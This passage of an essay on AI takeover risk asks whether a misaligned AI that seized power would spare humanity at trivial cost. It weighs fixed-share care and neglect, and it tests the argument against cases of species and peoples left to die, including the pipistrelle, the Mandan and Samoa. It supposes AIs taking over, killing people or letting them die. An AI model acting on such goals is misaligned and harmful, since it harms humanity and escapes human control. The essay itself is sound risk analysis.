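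The objection is strong against an AI that ignores scale in everything it does, because such an AI would treat a large gain as little better than a small one and so would plan badly. But an AI could be fully sensitive to scale in its main projects and also follow a rule against killing the people who were there first. Following the rule would take about a billionth of its resources, which would hardly make it less capable. So a highly capable AI could still have fixed-share care, although its capability gives no reason to expect it.

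One commenter in the same discussion estimated that a kilogram of ideal computing material could perform 10³⁵ operations a second. If a comfortable human life takes up 100 times a person's weight in matter, about 8 tonnes, that matter could instead perform nearly 10³⁹ operations each second. The commenter equated one second of this computing to 3 billion years of work by all the computers that now exist, and concluded that an AI would not keep people in biological form. An AI with linear returns would have a very strong reason not to. Yet 8 tonnes for each of 8 billion people is about one part in 90 billion of Earth's mass, and an AI with fixed-share care might readily give that up.

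Developers might be able to influence whether an AI preserves humanity. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposed training AIs to be risk-averse in the way humans are. A misaligned but risk-averse AI would prefer a guaranteed modest payment to a gamble on taking over the world, so it would make a deal with humans instead of rebelling. In standard decision theory, risk aversion about resources is mathematically the same as diminishing returns on them, so this training might also produce AIs that would preserve humanity even if they had only a small reason to.

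But the AIs that took over would probably not be the ones the training had worked on. An AI with strictly logarithmic returns would refuse any gamble that might leave it with nothing, while one with linear returns would give up a guaranteed star for a one-in-a-billion chance of 4 billion galaxies. If both kinds existed, the AIs that tried to take over would more often have linear returns, and such AIs need to care more about humanity before they will preserve it.

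### Other causes

Even an AI with fixed-share care might divide its wealth among too many causes. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes described an AI that sincerely wants to give small shares of its wealth to humanity and a vast number of other causes. Humanity's share would be too small to cover the galaxies lost through delay.

Suppose the AI sets aside a fraction b of its resources for minor causes and divides it equally among n of them. Humanity gets b/n, which is enough only if it is at least c. If the AI gave away the same fraction as Arnault, about 0.0006, it could support roughly 600,000 causes that each took a billionth of its resources. A hundred goals wouldn't come close to using that up, but Gwern's older AIs might if every running copy had its own claim.

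The limit rises to 600 million causes if each takes only a trillionth, the rough estimate for keeping people as uploads. An AI with many causes would therefore have a reason to choose uploads over a living Earth. A reader of Greenblatt's notes went further, comparing an AI's wish for living humans to a person's wish for a pet, which a plush toy might satisfy. A convincing imitation of humanity could take fewer resources than the real thing, but it would not satisfy an AI that cared about what the existing people wanted.

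Some causes would compete for Earth itself. The peaches commenter pointed out that if small motives matter, so do small motives to do something else with the planet. An AI might have faint wishes to maximise economic growth, restore the ecosystem, make Earth beautiful or fill it with rewarding work for a personal assistant, and several of these could kill everyone. Greenblatt replied that he had allowed for such motives, and that an AI could destroy Earth for some other purpose and still keep people alive elsewhere. That would work if the AI wanted the planet, but not if it wanted to change the people.

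An AI that cared about more kinds of creature could also need more resources to preserve them. Another reader considered an AI that values whales and chimpanzees as much as humans. Moving everyone into shelters would not be enough, because the AI would also have to look after countless animals and deal with the complex ecosystems they depend on. Greenblatt thought an AI would more naturally care about human preferences, but accepted the point. An AI that did value other animals this much might find it simpler to preserve a living Earth, if it cared enough to give up the resources needed.

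### Attention

An agent can be willing to spend resources on something and still never do it. It has to notice the task, work out how to do it and see it through, and that effort can outweigh the value of the result. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the sugar to feed an anthill would be a negligible expense. Most people would have nothing against the ants being well fed, but hardly anyone puts sugar out for them.

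Greenblatt's notes list neglect as one way an AI that cares slightly about humans could still fail to keep them alive. He thinks that people and organisations almost never do a good job of very small tasks that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. An AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and he considers it plausible but unlikely that one would want to keep humans alive and never get round to it.

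He is probably right to think it unlikely, because a superintelligence could assign a copy of itself to a minor task and lose very little. Humanity would also be harder for the AI to overlook than ants are for us, because an AI that had just taken over from humans would have spent a lot of effort predicting what they would do. Timing is a more serious problem. The AI would have to act before its factories made Earth unlivable, when it had the fewest machines to spare and each one contributed the most to its growth. If it decided to preserve people a year later, they might already be dead.

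An AI also has many chances to drop a plan that takes many steps. The peaches commenter imagined an AI that chooses partly at random but is more likely to pick options it values more. If it cared slightly about Earth and could save it with a single choice, there would be some chance that it did. If it had to choose Earth again at every step, that chance would shrink quickly. For example, a one-in-ten chance at each of six steps would leave a one-in-a-million chance of finishing. A capable AI might avoid this by committing to a plan at the start. Still, the example is a reason not to put much weight on a model's answer to a quick question about what it would do.

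The payment rule assumes that the AI weighs gains and losses sensibly. John Clark Levin, who criticised Greenblatt's notes in a series of short posts, doubts that a rogue AI would do this. He argues that when present AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona, and he expects a significant fraction of future cases to be similar. His example is an AI that runs a high-energy physics experiment, gets a result that overturns its understanding of the world, and sets out to kill everyone even at great loss and risk to itself. An AI in that state might reject a bargain that any rational agent would take, so people would have little protection even if preserving them took few resources.

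## What happened to species that were cheap to save?

Human societies have often been able to save a species at little cost, and what they did is some of the best evidence about how a powerful agent treats a weaker party it could easily preserve. The evidence is indirect, since a government is not a single mind and nobody trained it the way developers train an AI. But Christiano's case rests partly on what humans will pay for things they care about only slightly, and their spending on endangered species measures that directly.

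### Which cases count

A species was cheap to save if people knew it was declining, a remedy with a reasonable chance of working was available at the time, and the rescue would have cost the powerful party little relative to its means. The threshold for "little" is a thousandth of what the responsible government spent in a year, and the cost had to be below it.

Most extinctions don't show whether people will save a species when doing so is cheap, because people never had that choice. Black rats reached Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, in 1899, and the island's two native rat species died out within a few years. Scientists much later blamed a disease that the black rats carried, which nobody at the time knew about or could have treated. *This is the way the world ends*, a study of Australian invertebrates, estimates that about 9,000 species have died out since Europeans colonised the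 continent, although the figure could be anywhere from 1,465 to 56,828. Australian environmental law lists only one of them as extinct. Many of the others probably vanished before anyone had discovered them, so nobody decided against saving them. An AI could not lose humanity in that way, because it would know that people exist.

### The Christmas Island pipistrelle

The best-documented recent failure also happened on Christmas Island. The Christmas Island pipistrelle, an insect-eating bat weighing about 3.5 grams, lived nowhere else. The Invasive Species Council's *Extinct* quotes a recollection that in the early 1900s the bats flew in through open doors and sometimes fell into people's soup. They were still common in 1984.

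Lindy Lumsden, a bat biologist, found the bats at 31 per cent of the 42 sites she surveyed in 1994. By 1998 they had disappeared from the north-east of the island. The Australian government listed the species as endangered in 2001 and adopted a recovery plan in 2004. The plan called for monitoring, research into the cause of the decline and protection of the wild population, but it had no instructions for what to do if the decline continued.

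In 2005 an assessment for the government warned that the bat would be extinct by 2008 if current trends continued. The Australian Mammal Society and the Australasian Bat Society wrote to the environment minister, who replied that nobody could reverse the decline without identifying the threat. The government provided A$100,000 for research. John Woinarski, a conservation biologist who wrote a book about the case, says in Australian Geographic's "The first irretrievable failure of the EPBC Act" that many biologists had seen the danger by 2002 or 2003. They told their superiors that the bat would probably be gone by around 2009.

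In 2006 the Threatened Species Scientific Committee, a group of experts advising the minister, recommended reclassifying the bat as critically endangered. It said "radical conservation action" such as captive breeding might become necessary, but it wanted money spent first on finding or stopping the cause of the decline. The scientists monitoring the bat wanted to capture some at once as insurance. Perhaps 500 to 1,000 were left in early 2007. Park staff contacted zoos in Singapore and Darwin, and in May 2008 they hired Lumsden to report on captive breeding. A grant application that year for research into the main threat failed.

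Lumsden's report arrived on 19 January 2009. She thought there might be fewer than 20 bats left and warned that they were likely to be extinct within six months. She recommended capturing the survivors immediately and breeding them on the island for ten years. The estimated cost in the committee's papers was A$4.9 million, or A$490,000 a year. The Australian government spent more than A$300 billion in 2008–09, so each year of the programme would have cost less than one part in 600,000 of its annual spending. The government had already spent about A$470,000 on the recovery plan over five years, and around A$4 million on killing yellow crazy ants, an invasive species that threatened much of the island's wildlife.

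The committee met by telephone on 3 February. Its chair, Bob Beeton, had circulated a paper that called the proposal "highly experimental". He asked whether it made sense to spend large sums on single species when the island's whole ecosystem was in decline. Members worried that capturing the last bats might harm them, that there were too few to found a colony, and that nobody knew enough about keeping them. They concluded that the pipistrelle would almost inevitably die out in the wild and that captive breeding might not save it. They recommended a three-month trial on a common relative from the mainland, after which the government could decide about the pipistrelle. On 16 February the minister, Peter Garrett, accepted their advice and said that an immediate breeding programme carried "unacceptably high risks".

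Garrett also said that the committee knew of no captive breeding programme for microbats anywhere. Dedee Woodside, who had introduced bat breeding to Australian zoos, told a new expert group that keepers had already bred four insect-eating species through several generations. She offered to arrange the zoos' help. Chris Tidemann, who had studied the pipistrelle in the 1980s, was more pessimistic. He had found the bat very hard to feed by hand and thought its teeth were too fine for mealworms. The expert group replied that beetles, which are harder than mealworms, made up about a quarter of the bat's diet.

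The group visited the island at the end of March and took until 28 June to recommend capturing the bats "as soon as practicable". The government agreed on 1 July. Biologists searched for four weeks in August and found one bat, which they could not catch. Their equipment last picked up its call on 26 August 2009.

Whether the pipistrelle was cheap to save depends on the date. In 2006 and 2007 there were hundreds of bats, the decline was clear, and keepers had decades of experience with related species. By January 2009 the committee's doubts were reasonable, though waiting for a three-month trial made little sense when the bats were forecast to die out within six months. Woinarski, Garnett and colleagues (2017), in *The contribution of policy, law, management, research, and advocacy failings*, judged the extinction predictable and probably preventable, but acknowledged that the 2009 appeal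 might have come too late.

The committee weighed the A$4.9 million against other ways of helping wildlife on Christmas Island, and by that standard it was a lot of money. An AI could make the same comparison if one part of it had a fixed budget for minor causes.

The sum was also a far larger share of the Australian budget than the share of its resources an AI would need to preserve humanity. A billionth of that budget was about A$300 a year, which would not have fed a bat colony for long. The refusal therefore doesn't show that humans decline to give up a billionth of their resources, but it does show that a species can be lost while an agent is still discussing whether to save it.

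### Why nobody acted

Martin, Nally and colleagues (2012), in *Acting fast helps avoid extinction*, interviewed scientists and officials and reconstructed the decision. In their account, the government had four choices in 2006: start captive breeding; keep researching the threats, which would doom the bat but might help other species; openly decide to let the bat go extinct and spend the money elsewhere; or put off deciding. It put off deciding. Martin and colleagues accept that letting the bat go extinct might have been defensible if a rescue had looked too unlikely to succeed to justify the money, but they found no sign that anyone had decided to do so.

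They blame the way the government organised the work. The people who knew most about the bat had no authority to act and were several layers of bureaucracy away from those who did. The monitoring programme set no population level at which someone would have to intervene. No official was responsible for preventing the extinction, so none was accountable for it. Woinarski and colleagues add that Australian law did not make it an offence to cause an extinction or to neglect reasonable steps to prevent one.

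The orange-bellied parrot, a small migratory bird that breeds in Tasmania, had a group responsible for it. By the early 1980s there were fewer than 150 in the wild. Governments, universities and conservation groups set up a joint recovery team in 1983, which started a captive population in 1986. In March 2010 the team reviewed all the monitoring data and concluded that the parrot would die out in the wild within three to five years. Within a day, it began work on catching more birds to strengthen the captive population. Within three weeks it had drafted a plan, and ministers backed it. The team took 21 more young birds into captivity the following season, and by 2011 the captive population exceeded 170.

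The comparison supports the idea that a rescue needs someone whose job it is, but it is an imperfect test. The parrot team had about 170 captive birds and over twenty years' experience of breeding them, while the bat's advocates were asking to start from nothing. The team's record was also mixed, since releasing 264 captive-bred parrots between 1994 and 2006 had not established a second wild population. Some of the paper's authors, including Lumsden, had worked on the two species. A brightly coloured parrot also attracts more sympathy than a tiny bat. Martin told Mongabay that if the pipistrelle had looked like a panda, a captive breeding programme would have begun much earlier.

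### Two more Australian losses

The Bramble Cay melomys, a small rodent, lived only on a five-hectare island in the Torres Strait that rises no more than three metres above the sea. Biologists estimated that there were several hundred in the late 1970s and about 90 in 1998. A comparable survey in 2004 recorded 12. The last reported sighting was in 2009, and a thorough search in 2014 found none. Storm surges, made worse by rising seas, had probably flooded the island.

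The government listed the melomys as endangered in 2000. The species lived on a single sandbank, so establishing a second population was an obvious precaution, but the 2008 recovery plan did not include captive breeding or moving animals elsewhere. Woinarski and colleagues say that Queensland's environment department, or one or two people in it, opposed captive breeding in general and would not accept a plan that included it. They found no record of any conservation work for the species and thought the government had probably paid only for the plan. A biologist quoted in Australian Geographic's *Another mammal is gone. When will we learn?* said that a captive colony would have been "pretty easy to do". Officials eventually approved a breeding programme, but approval and planning took five months, and by then there were no animals to catch.

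No one has estimated the cost of rescuing the melomys, but rodents are easier to keep than bats. The melomys is the clearest case of a government failing to make even a small effort, seemingly in part because one office disliked the method. In 2013 the government also rejected an application for the first substantial research project on the species, though this probably made no difference because the animal may already have been extinct.

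The Christmas Island forest skink, a lizard, vanished in a similar way. Biologists had recorded a serious decline by the late 1990s. An environment department employee who knew the species well tried to nominate it for legal protection in 2006, but a superior told him not to. In 2009 the department tried to collect some skinks for breeding, but could catch only three, all female. The government listed the species as critically endangered in January 2014, and the last captive died on 31 May. The Threatened Species Recovery Hub, a research programme, called spending on the three lost species "miserly".

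Yet two other lizards from the same island, the blue-tailed skink and Lister's gecko, survive because the same department bred them in captivity. Both disappeared from the wild shortly after the forest skink did. According to Woinarski and colleagues, the loss of the pipistrelle and the forest skink prompted the department to start the breeding programme. The lizards were no more popular than the bat, and the government's resources had hardly changed, but officials had just watched a species die out while they deliberated. An AI could not learn to save humanity this way, because there is only one human species to lose.

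### The vaquita

The vaquita is a small porpoise that lives only in the upper Gulf of California. There were about 567 in 1997, according to Scientific American. Everyone agrees that the species is close to extinction because vaquitas drown in gillnets, long walls of mesh that fishermen set for shrimp and for a large fish called the totoaba. The totoaba's swim bladder can sell for up to $10,000 in Asia, as Martinez and Morland reported in *World's Rarest Porpoise Battles Extinction As Mexico Shrinks Protected Area* (2026).

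*Vaquita Research Campaign 2025* (Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest count, from a survey in September 2025. Underwater recorders guided two ships to where vaquitas were calling, and the observers together estimated a 67 per cent chance that they had seen between 7 and 10 different animals. At least one or two were calves. The most likely range was 6 to 8 in 2024 and 8 to 12 in 2023.

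Scientific American called the new figure the first increase since tracking began, but the survey team thought the numbers too uncertain to show a trend. In the area it searched, the team did rule out a continuing decline of about 45 per cent a year, the rate earlier studies had found. The count is a minimum, because vaquitas move in and out of the survey area and windy weather made them harder to see. Carrasco (2026), in *Conanp reporta avistamiento de tres vaquitas marinas; no pudieron fotografiarlas*, reported that a training expedition that year, which was not a new count, saw three vaquitas but could not photograph them because of bad weather.

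Mexico has a remedy that works where it is used. In a small core zone, it has sunk concrete blocks with hooks that snag nets, and fishermen avoid the area. The zone and its extension cover only 12 per cent of the range that vaquitas used in 2015. About a fifth of the sightings in 2025 were outside both areas, where gillnets remained a danger.

In October 2026 the Mexican government reduced the area in which it bans gillnets from 11,106 to 1,562 square kilometres. Lorenzo Rojas-Bracho, who chairs the international recovery committee and helped lead the 2025 survey, defended the decision. He argued that the larger zone did not protect vaquitas in practice because nobody could patrol it, and that inspectors should concentrate on the places where the animals live (Aristegui Noticias, *La ciencia detrás de la reducción del área de la vaquita marina*, 2026). *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections*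 (2026), by the campaign group the Center for Biological Diversity, argues that the change opens most of the remaining habitat to the nets that kill vaquitas, and that the animals do not stay within the zone's boundaries.

Rojas-Bracho's argument depends on better enforcement inside the smaller zone, and Mexico has been slow to provide it. The government promised the parties to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, that it would track small boats in the vaquita's habitat by May 2024. The system was still not running in October 2026, according to *Ni para cuándo comience a operar monitoreo de embarcaciones menores* (Méndez, 2026).

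The biologist Gerardo Ceballos told Martinez and Morland that a very minimal government investment would secure the vaquita's survival. The investment in boats and inspectors would probably be small, but a working fishing ban also takes income from fishing towns. In 2015 Mexico set aside about $70 million over two years to compensate them. That was a little more than a ten-thousandth of federal spending, so the vaquita still counts as cheap to save. The state could spare the money, but some of the fishermen would lose their living and the traffickers would lose a fortune, and both groups can break the ban. Rival AIs that agreed to spare humanity would have a similar problem enforcing their agreement.

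### Rescues that worked

Tens of millions of American bison once lived on the Great Plains, and commercial hunters had killed nearly all of them by the mid-1880s. The decline was widely known, and in 1874 Congress passed a bill to restrict the killing. The bill would have cost almost nothing, but President Ulysses Grant did not sign it. Some officials welcomed the slaughter because it deprived the peoples of the Plains of their food. In 1889 William Hornaday, a taxidermist at the US National Museum, counted 1,091 bison left in North America, including captives.

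Private owners did much of the early work of saving the bison. In Texas, Mary Ann Goodnight persuaded her rancher husband to raise orphaned calves. In Montana, the ranchers Michel Pablo and Charles Allard bought about a dozen bison in 1884 from a small herd that a Pend d'Oreille man had brought across the mountains. Some owners were fond of the animals, and others hoped to sell them or cross them with cattle. Congress gave Yellowstone National Park's bison effective legal protection in 1894. Poachers had left only about two dozen wild bison in the park by 1902, when Congress provided $15,000 to buy more.

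Hornaday went on to run the Bronx Zoo and helped found the American Bison Society in 1905, with President Theodore Roosevelt as its honorary president. The society wanted to save the bison as an emblem of the frontier. In 1908 Congress voted $40,000 for a fenced bison range in Montana, about 1/16,000 of federal spending that year, and the society raised about $10,000 from donors for the animals. Today about 30,000 bison live in conservation herds and several hundred thousand more live on ranches.

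The rescue cost the government little partly because the Salish and Kootenai bore some of the cost. The Montana range was on their Flathead Reservation, and the government took the land without their consent. The rescue also came very late. The United States could have saved far more bison for less money in 1874, but it acted only once bison were rare enough to be valued.

The California condor, a vulture with a three-metre wingspan, took longer and cost much more to save. Martin and colleagues, drawing on a study of conservation leadership, write that its numbers fell from 150 to 27 during sixty years of top-down management. In the 1980s a biologist who knew the bird well led a change of approach, and by 1987 the programme had brought every surviving condor into captivity. Many conservationists objected, and the National Audubon Society sued to stop the capture of the last wild ones. By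 2010 there were 195 condors in captivity and 188 in the wild. Agencies and donors had spent about $35 million by the mid-2000s. They are still paying, with no end date, because condors swallow lead from bullets in the carcasses they eat and need treatment for poisoning.

The same leadership study covers the po'ouli, a small Hawaiian bird. Officials were cautious, and the field workers who knew the bird best couldn't make decisions. By the time the agency decided to capture the remaining birds, there were only three, and the attempt failed.

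Two other birds recovered from numbers almost as low. In 1980 there were five black robins on New Zealand's Chatham Islands, and only one female, known as Old Blue, was producing young. Don Merton of the New Zealand Wildlife Service moved her eggs to the nests of another species, the Chatham Islands tit, so that she would lay again. The roughly 300 black robins alive today all descend from her. The rescue mainly required a few skilled people, boats and patience, along with thousands of trees planted earlier to restore a nearby island's forest.

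In 1974, only four Mauritius kestrels were known to survive in the wild. The ecologist Norman Myers suggested in *The Sinking Ark* (1979) that conservationists might do better to abandon the kestrel and spend the money on species with better prospects. That same year Carl Jones, a Welsh biologist, took over the kestrel project. He removed eggs so that the females would lay more, hatched the removed eggs in incubators, and gave the wild pairs extra food. Within about twenty-five years there were several hundred kestrels.

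Garrett's advisers had up to 20 bats to work with when they judged the risk too high. The robins and kestrels don't prove them wrong, since birds will replace lost eggs and most bats bear only one or two young a year. But both cases weaken the claim that a small founding population makes a rescue hopeless. They also show that a skilled and stubborn person could save a species that reasonable observers had given up on. An AI would have more skill than Merton or Jones, but whether it would be as stubborn in trying to save humanity depends on its goals.

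### How many extinctions have people prevented?

Famous cases can mislead in either direction because writers choose them for the story. Friederike Bolam and colleagues were more systematic in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021). They gathered information on birds and mammals that had come close to extinction and asked experts how likely each would have been to die out without help. They concluded that conservation had prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions since 1993. Over the same period, 10 birds and 5 mammals died out or probably did. Without conservation, the extinction rate would have been about three to four times as high.

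Among birds and mammals close to extinction, people have recently saved at least as many species as they have lost, and probably two or three times as many. This supports the view that a powerful agent that cares slightly will act on that care. The estimate relies on expert judgement about what would have happened without conservation, and conservationists may overrate their own work. But a broader review suggests that conservation usually helps. In *The positive impact of conservation action* (2024), Penny Langhammer and colleagues examined 186 studies that compared places or species with and without conservation measures. The measures improved matters or at least slowed the decline in about two-thirds of the comparisons.

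Law seems to matter a great deal to whether a species is saved. *Implications of extinction in law* credits the US Endangered Species Act with preventing hundreds of extinctions and restoring almost 40 species to the point where they no longer needed listing. In Australia, by contrast, the minister may choose whether to list a species, protect its habitat or draw up a recovery plan, and almost nothing in the law can force a decision. The American law has often worked at the expense of industry, so some of its successes were not cheap. A legal duty can save a species that nobody in office particularly likes, but only because someone can take the government to court, and humans would have no such court after an AI takeover.

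### What it would take to save the rest

Donal McCarthy and colleagues estimated the cost of reducing extinction risk for threatened species in *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets* (2012). They started with birds, the best-studied group, and estimated that moving every threatened bird species one step down the Red List, the international scale of extinction risk, would cost between $0.88 billion and $1.23 billion a year for a decade. They then used the relative costs of conserving other animals and plants to estimate a cost of $3.41–4.76 billion a year for all species known to be threatened, according to the University of Cambridge's *New study costs out key conservation targets*.

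World output in 2012 was about $75 trillion, so the $4 billion needed for species was roughly one part in 19,000 of it. Protecting the most important sites for wildlife would have cost another $76 billion a year. McCarthy remarked that the two together came to less than a fifth of what consumers spent on soft drinks, so the species bill alone was less than 1 per cent of that spending.

Funders were providing 12 per cent of what threatened birds needed, or between about $105 million and $150 million a year. Opponents of the cheapness argument can point out that humanity was richer than ever and still left nearly nine-tenths of a trivial cost unfunded. Supporters can use the same figures. A billionth of world output in 2012 was $75,000, and people were spending more than a thousand times that on threatened birds alone. If an AI cared about humanity as much as humans care about threatened birds,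 and spent the same fixed share of its resources on humanity, it would easily spend enough to preserve a living Earth.

The second reading is a better use of the figures because it compares the same quantity in both cases, the share of its resources that an agent gives up. But it supports only a conclusion that is conditional on what the agent wants to save. The donors liked birds, and they funded some birds and not others. A species that needs a hundred dollars to survive can still die out if willing donors spend their thousands on other species.

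### Which species get the money

Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman studied that choice in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), using American government spending from 1989 to 1991. They compared "scientific" characteristics, such as how endangered a species was and how distinct it was from its relatives, with "visceral" ones, such as its size and whether it was a mammal or a bird. The visceral characteristics explained spending better. Larger animals received more money, and species in greater danger received less after adjusting for the other factors. In a later paper, they noted that more than half of the money had gone to ten species, including the bald eagle, the Florida panther and the grizzly bear.

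Conservation funding is still uneven. Benoit Guénard and colleagues (2025), in *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, analysed about 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years, worth almost $2 billion. Vertebrates received 83 per cent of the funding, and plants and invertebrates less than 7 per cent each. About 29 per cent went to species that were not threatened, while almost 94 per cent of threatened species received nothing from these projects.

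Some of this neglect is deliberate. Under conservation triage, agencies concentrate on species that are distinctive, useful or likely to recover, and leave others without help. The pipistrelle had more than 30 close relatives, the melomys more than 20 and the forest skink more than 70, so a scoring system that rewards distinctiveness would have ranked all three low. Woinarski and colleagues suspect that such thinking contributed to the losses, although the Australian public had never agreed to it through legislation. They argue for a larger budget. Defenders of triage reply that agencies must work within the budget they have, and that spending money on a hopeless case may deprive two other species of their chance to survive.

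An AI with human tastes might rank humanity high on several of these measures. People are large animals, their only close surviving relatives are the apes, and they made the AI. But funders in these studies favoured creatures that resembled them or that they found attractive, and those preferences grew out of human evolution and culture, so an AI need not share them. An AI that used other criteria could let humanity die out even if saving it took few resources, as happened with the pipistrelle.

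## What happened to peoples who could have been spared at little cost?

Powerful societies have often feared weaker peoples and wanted their land and labour, motives that hardly arise in conservation. Nobody in the Australian government, for example, feared the pipistrelle or wanted anything it had.

Colonists have killed for gain, for example to clear people off land they meant to farm, and from fear or hatred, even when the killing brought them nothing. Governments have also let people die when saving them would have taken few resources. Only the cases of letting people die directly test the argument that a powerful AI would preserve humanity, because the argument predicts that a powerful agent with a slight motive to save people will do so when it takes few resources. The killings show that the desire for gain, fear or hatred can lead people to kill even when sparing the victims would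 take little.

Most real cases mix these, and historians often disagree about the mixture. The test for a cheap rescue is the same as for species, including the cost limit of a thousandth of a year's government spending.

### The Mandan and the vaccine

The Mandan lived in villages of earth lodges on the upper Missouri River, in what is now North Dakota. They farmed and traded, and by the 1830s they numbered perhaps 1,600 to 2,000. Smallpox had struck them before, but by then American doctors had been vaccinating against it for three decades.

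When smallpox spread across the central Plains in 1831 and 1832, federal agents begged Washington for help. On 5 May 1832, Congress passed the Indian Vaccination Act with $12,000 in funding, about 1/1,400 of federal spending that year. Pearson (2003) recounts in *Lewis Cass and the Politics of Disease* that Southern congressmen thought $6,000 was enough, and that ten senators voted against the bill. One of them, Buckner of Missouri, described Native Americans as a "natural enemy" who had killed settlers' infants.

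Pearson estimates that this programme and a smaller one in 1839 vaccinated at least 38,745 people. She puts the average cost at 27 cents a person, though her totals for spending and vaccinations give 38 cents. Vaccinating 2,000 Mandan at 38 cents each would have cost $760, or about 1/23,000 of federal spending, not counting the doctor's travel.

The vaccination programme did not reach the Mandan, the Arikara or their neighbours the Hidatsa. Lewis Cass, the secretary of war, ran the programme. Four days after the Act passed, he wrote to John Dougherty, the agent on the Missouri, that no surgeon was to go farther upriver than the Mandan, and that he thought the limit should be the Arikara, who lived downstream of them. Read literally, the order left room to vaccinate the Arikara and perhaps the Mandan. *Smallpox Among Indian Tribes*, from the state history site North Dakota Studies, treats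 the order as specifically excluding all three peoples, as Pearson does.

Historians have offered several explanations. David Ferch argued in 1983 that the fur trade on the upper river no longer paid, so the government had little reason to protect the people there. Michael Trimble argued in 1992 that the doctors started too late in the season and ran short of vaccine. Pearson accepts there were delays but finds no sign that anyone had planned to go farther upriver. Elbert Herring, the commissioner of Indian affairs, refused Dougherty's request to resume work on the Missouri the following year. Martin, one of the doctors, had reported that people held back because they feared the vaccine, and that their fear would fade once they saw it was harmless. Herring turned down a request from him too, on 5 January 1833, according to Prairie Public (2021).

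Pearson's own explanation is political. The peoples who received vaccine had treaties that suited the United States, and many were about to lose their land under the government's policy of removal. But in its 1825 treaties with the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara, the United States had accused them of hostilities against American citizens. Cass had written in 1826 that the tribes of the upper Missouri were beyond the influence of civilisation. Pearson's evidence is mainly the pattern of who received the vaccine, but her explanation fits that pattern better than the theory of unavoidable delay does.

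A fur company's steamboat continued upriver with sick people aboard and brought smallpox to the Mandan villages in June 1837. By the end of the year probably fewer than 150 Mandan were alive. Wikipedia's *Indian Vaccination Act of 1832* puts the loss at 90 per cent. Thousands of Hidatsa, Arikara, Assiniboine, Cree and Blackfeet also died. William Clark, the superintendent in St Louis, told Washington that nothing could have stopped the disease that summer.

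Events farther north count against him. William Todd, the trader in charge of the Hudson's Bay Company post at Fort Pelly, in what is now Saskatchewan, began vaccinating the Cree when he heard about the epidemic, and he showed them how to vaccinate others. The company had vaccine at its posts, and it depended on Native trappers for its furs. Many of the people the vaccine reached escaped the epidemic.

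Vaccinating the Mandan in 1832 would probably have saved a large part of the population. It would not have saved everyone, because vaccine often spoiled on the way, some people would have refused it, and children born later would have had no protection. The government had already set aside $12,000 for vaccination, and Herring had spent about $7,500 of it by February 1833, when he considered the work finished. The agent Henry Schoolcraft used $800 of the fund on an expedition in which mapping and prospecting took priority over vaccination.

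That unspent money is the most awkward fact here for the cheapness argument. A billionth of American output in 1832 was about a dollar, so the refusal doesn't show that people withhold help when it takes as small a share of their resources as an AI would need to give up. But cost was not the obstacle, since Cass would have had the same reasons for leaving the Mandan out if the vaccine had been free. He let them die when vaccinating them would have cost little, and hostility seems to have made him less willing to do it. He wasn't especially fond of the peoples he did vaccinate either, but he wanted to move them west, and smallpox would have got in the way.

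The Mandan survived as a people. They joined with the Hidatsa and Arikara, and the three are now one nation on the Fort Berthold Reservation in North Dakota.

### One epidemic, two Samoas

Hostility played a much smaller part in what happened in Samoa in 1918. Foreign powers had divided the islands in 1899, but Samoans on both sides shared a language and way of life. The US Navy governed about 8,000 people in American Samoa, in the east. New Zealand had seized the western islands from Germany in 1914, and Colonel Robert Logan administered them, with a population of about 38,000.

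The steamer *Talune* left Auckland during the worst wave of the influenza pandemic and docked at Apia, the main port of Western Samoa, on 7 November 1918 with sick passengers aboard. Officials in Fiji had quarantined the ship at an earlier stop, but those in Apia let its passengers ashore. About 8,500 people died, most of them within two months. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*, a study of the 2009 pandemic, gives the loss as 19 to 22 per cent of the population.

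The governor of American Samoa, Commander John Poyer, imposed a strict quarantine on arriving ships, and Samoans patrolled the coast to turn back boats from the west. Nobody in American Samoa died of influenza in 1918. *Back to the Future*, a review of the pandemic's lessons, treats the difference between the two territories as the most striking example of what quarantine at sea could do.

The comparison is imperfect because American Samoa was smaller and had less shipping to watch, and the *Talune* did not call there. Quarantine failed in many other places because governments imposed it too late or infected travellers had no symptoms yet. Officials in Britain and South Africa dismissed it as impractical.

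But distance alone rarely kept influenza from reaching an island. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* identifies only one area of the South Pacific, the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji, that the pandemic did not reach between 1918 and 1922. Strict quarantine kept the virus out of four Pacific territories for a time, and it seems to have done less damage when it did arrive. Australia, which acted before it had any cases from the second wave, held the disease off until December 1918. So Logan could have held a ship at anchor for a week or so, with a good chance of at least delaying the epidemic.

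Help was also available once people began to die. Poyer offered medical assistance, but Logan did not accept it. An Australian relief party arrived in December with a crude vaccine made from dead bacteria. It contained no virus, because nobody yet knew that a virus caused influenza, but Shanks (2018) suggests in *The 'Influenza' Vaccine Used during the Samoan Pandemic of 1918* that it may still have done some good. A commission of inquiry criticised Logan's administration in 1919, and New Zealand apologised to Samoa in 2002.

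New Zealand gained nothing from these deaths, and nobody has shown that Logan wanted them. His administration failed to act on the day when acting would have been easiest. Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people to roughly the kind of neglect that Greenblatt thought unlikely in an AI. Of these cases, this is also the closest to death as a by-product of industrial expansion, since the virus arrived on an ordinary trading voyage. An AI would presumably be better than Logan at predicting how its activity would affect the people nearby, but it might have less reason to care. The Americans at Pago Pago could catch influenza themselves, so Poyer's quarantine protected his own staff as well as the Samoans, whereas an AI's machines might work well in conditions that killed people.

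### Tasmania and Newfoundland

Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British founded a colony there in 1803. European sealers were already working the islands of Bass Strait, to the north, and some of them kidnapped Aboriginal women, as Flinders Council's *Tasmanian Aboriginal History in the Furneaux Region* records. In the 1820s settlers took over the open grasslands for sheep. The fighting that followed, from 1824 to 1831, is known as the Black War.

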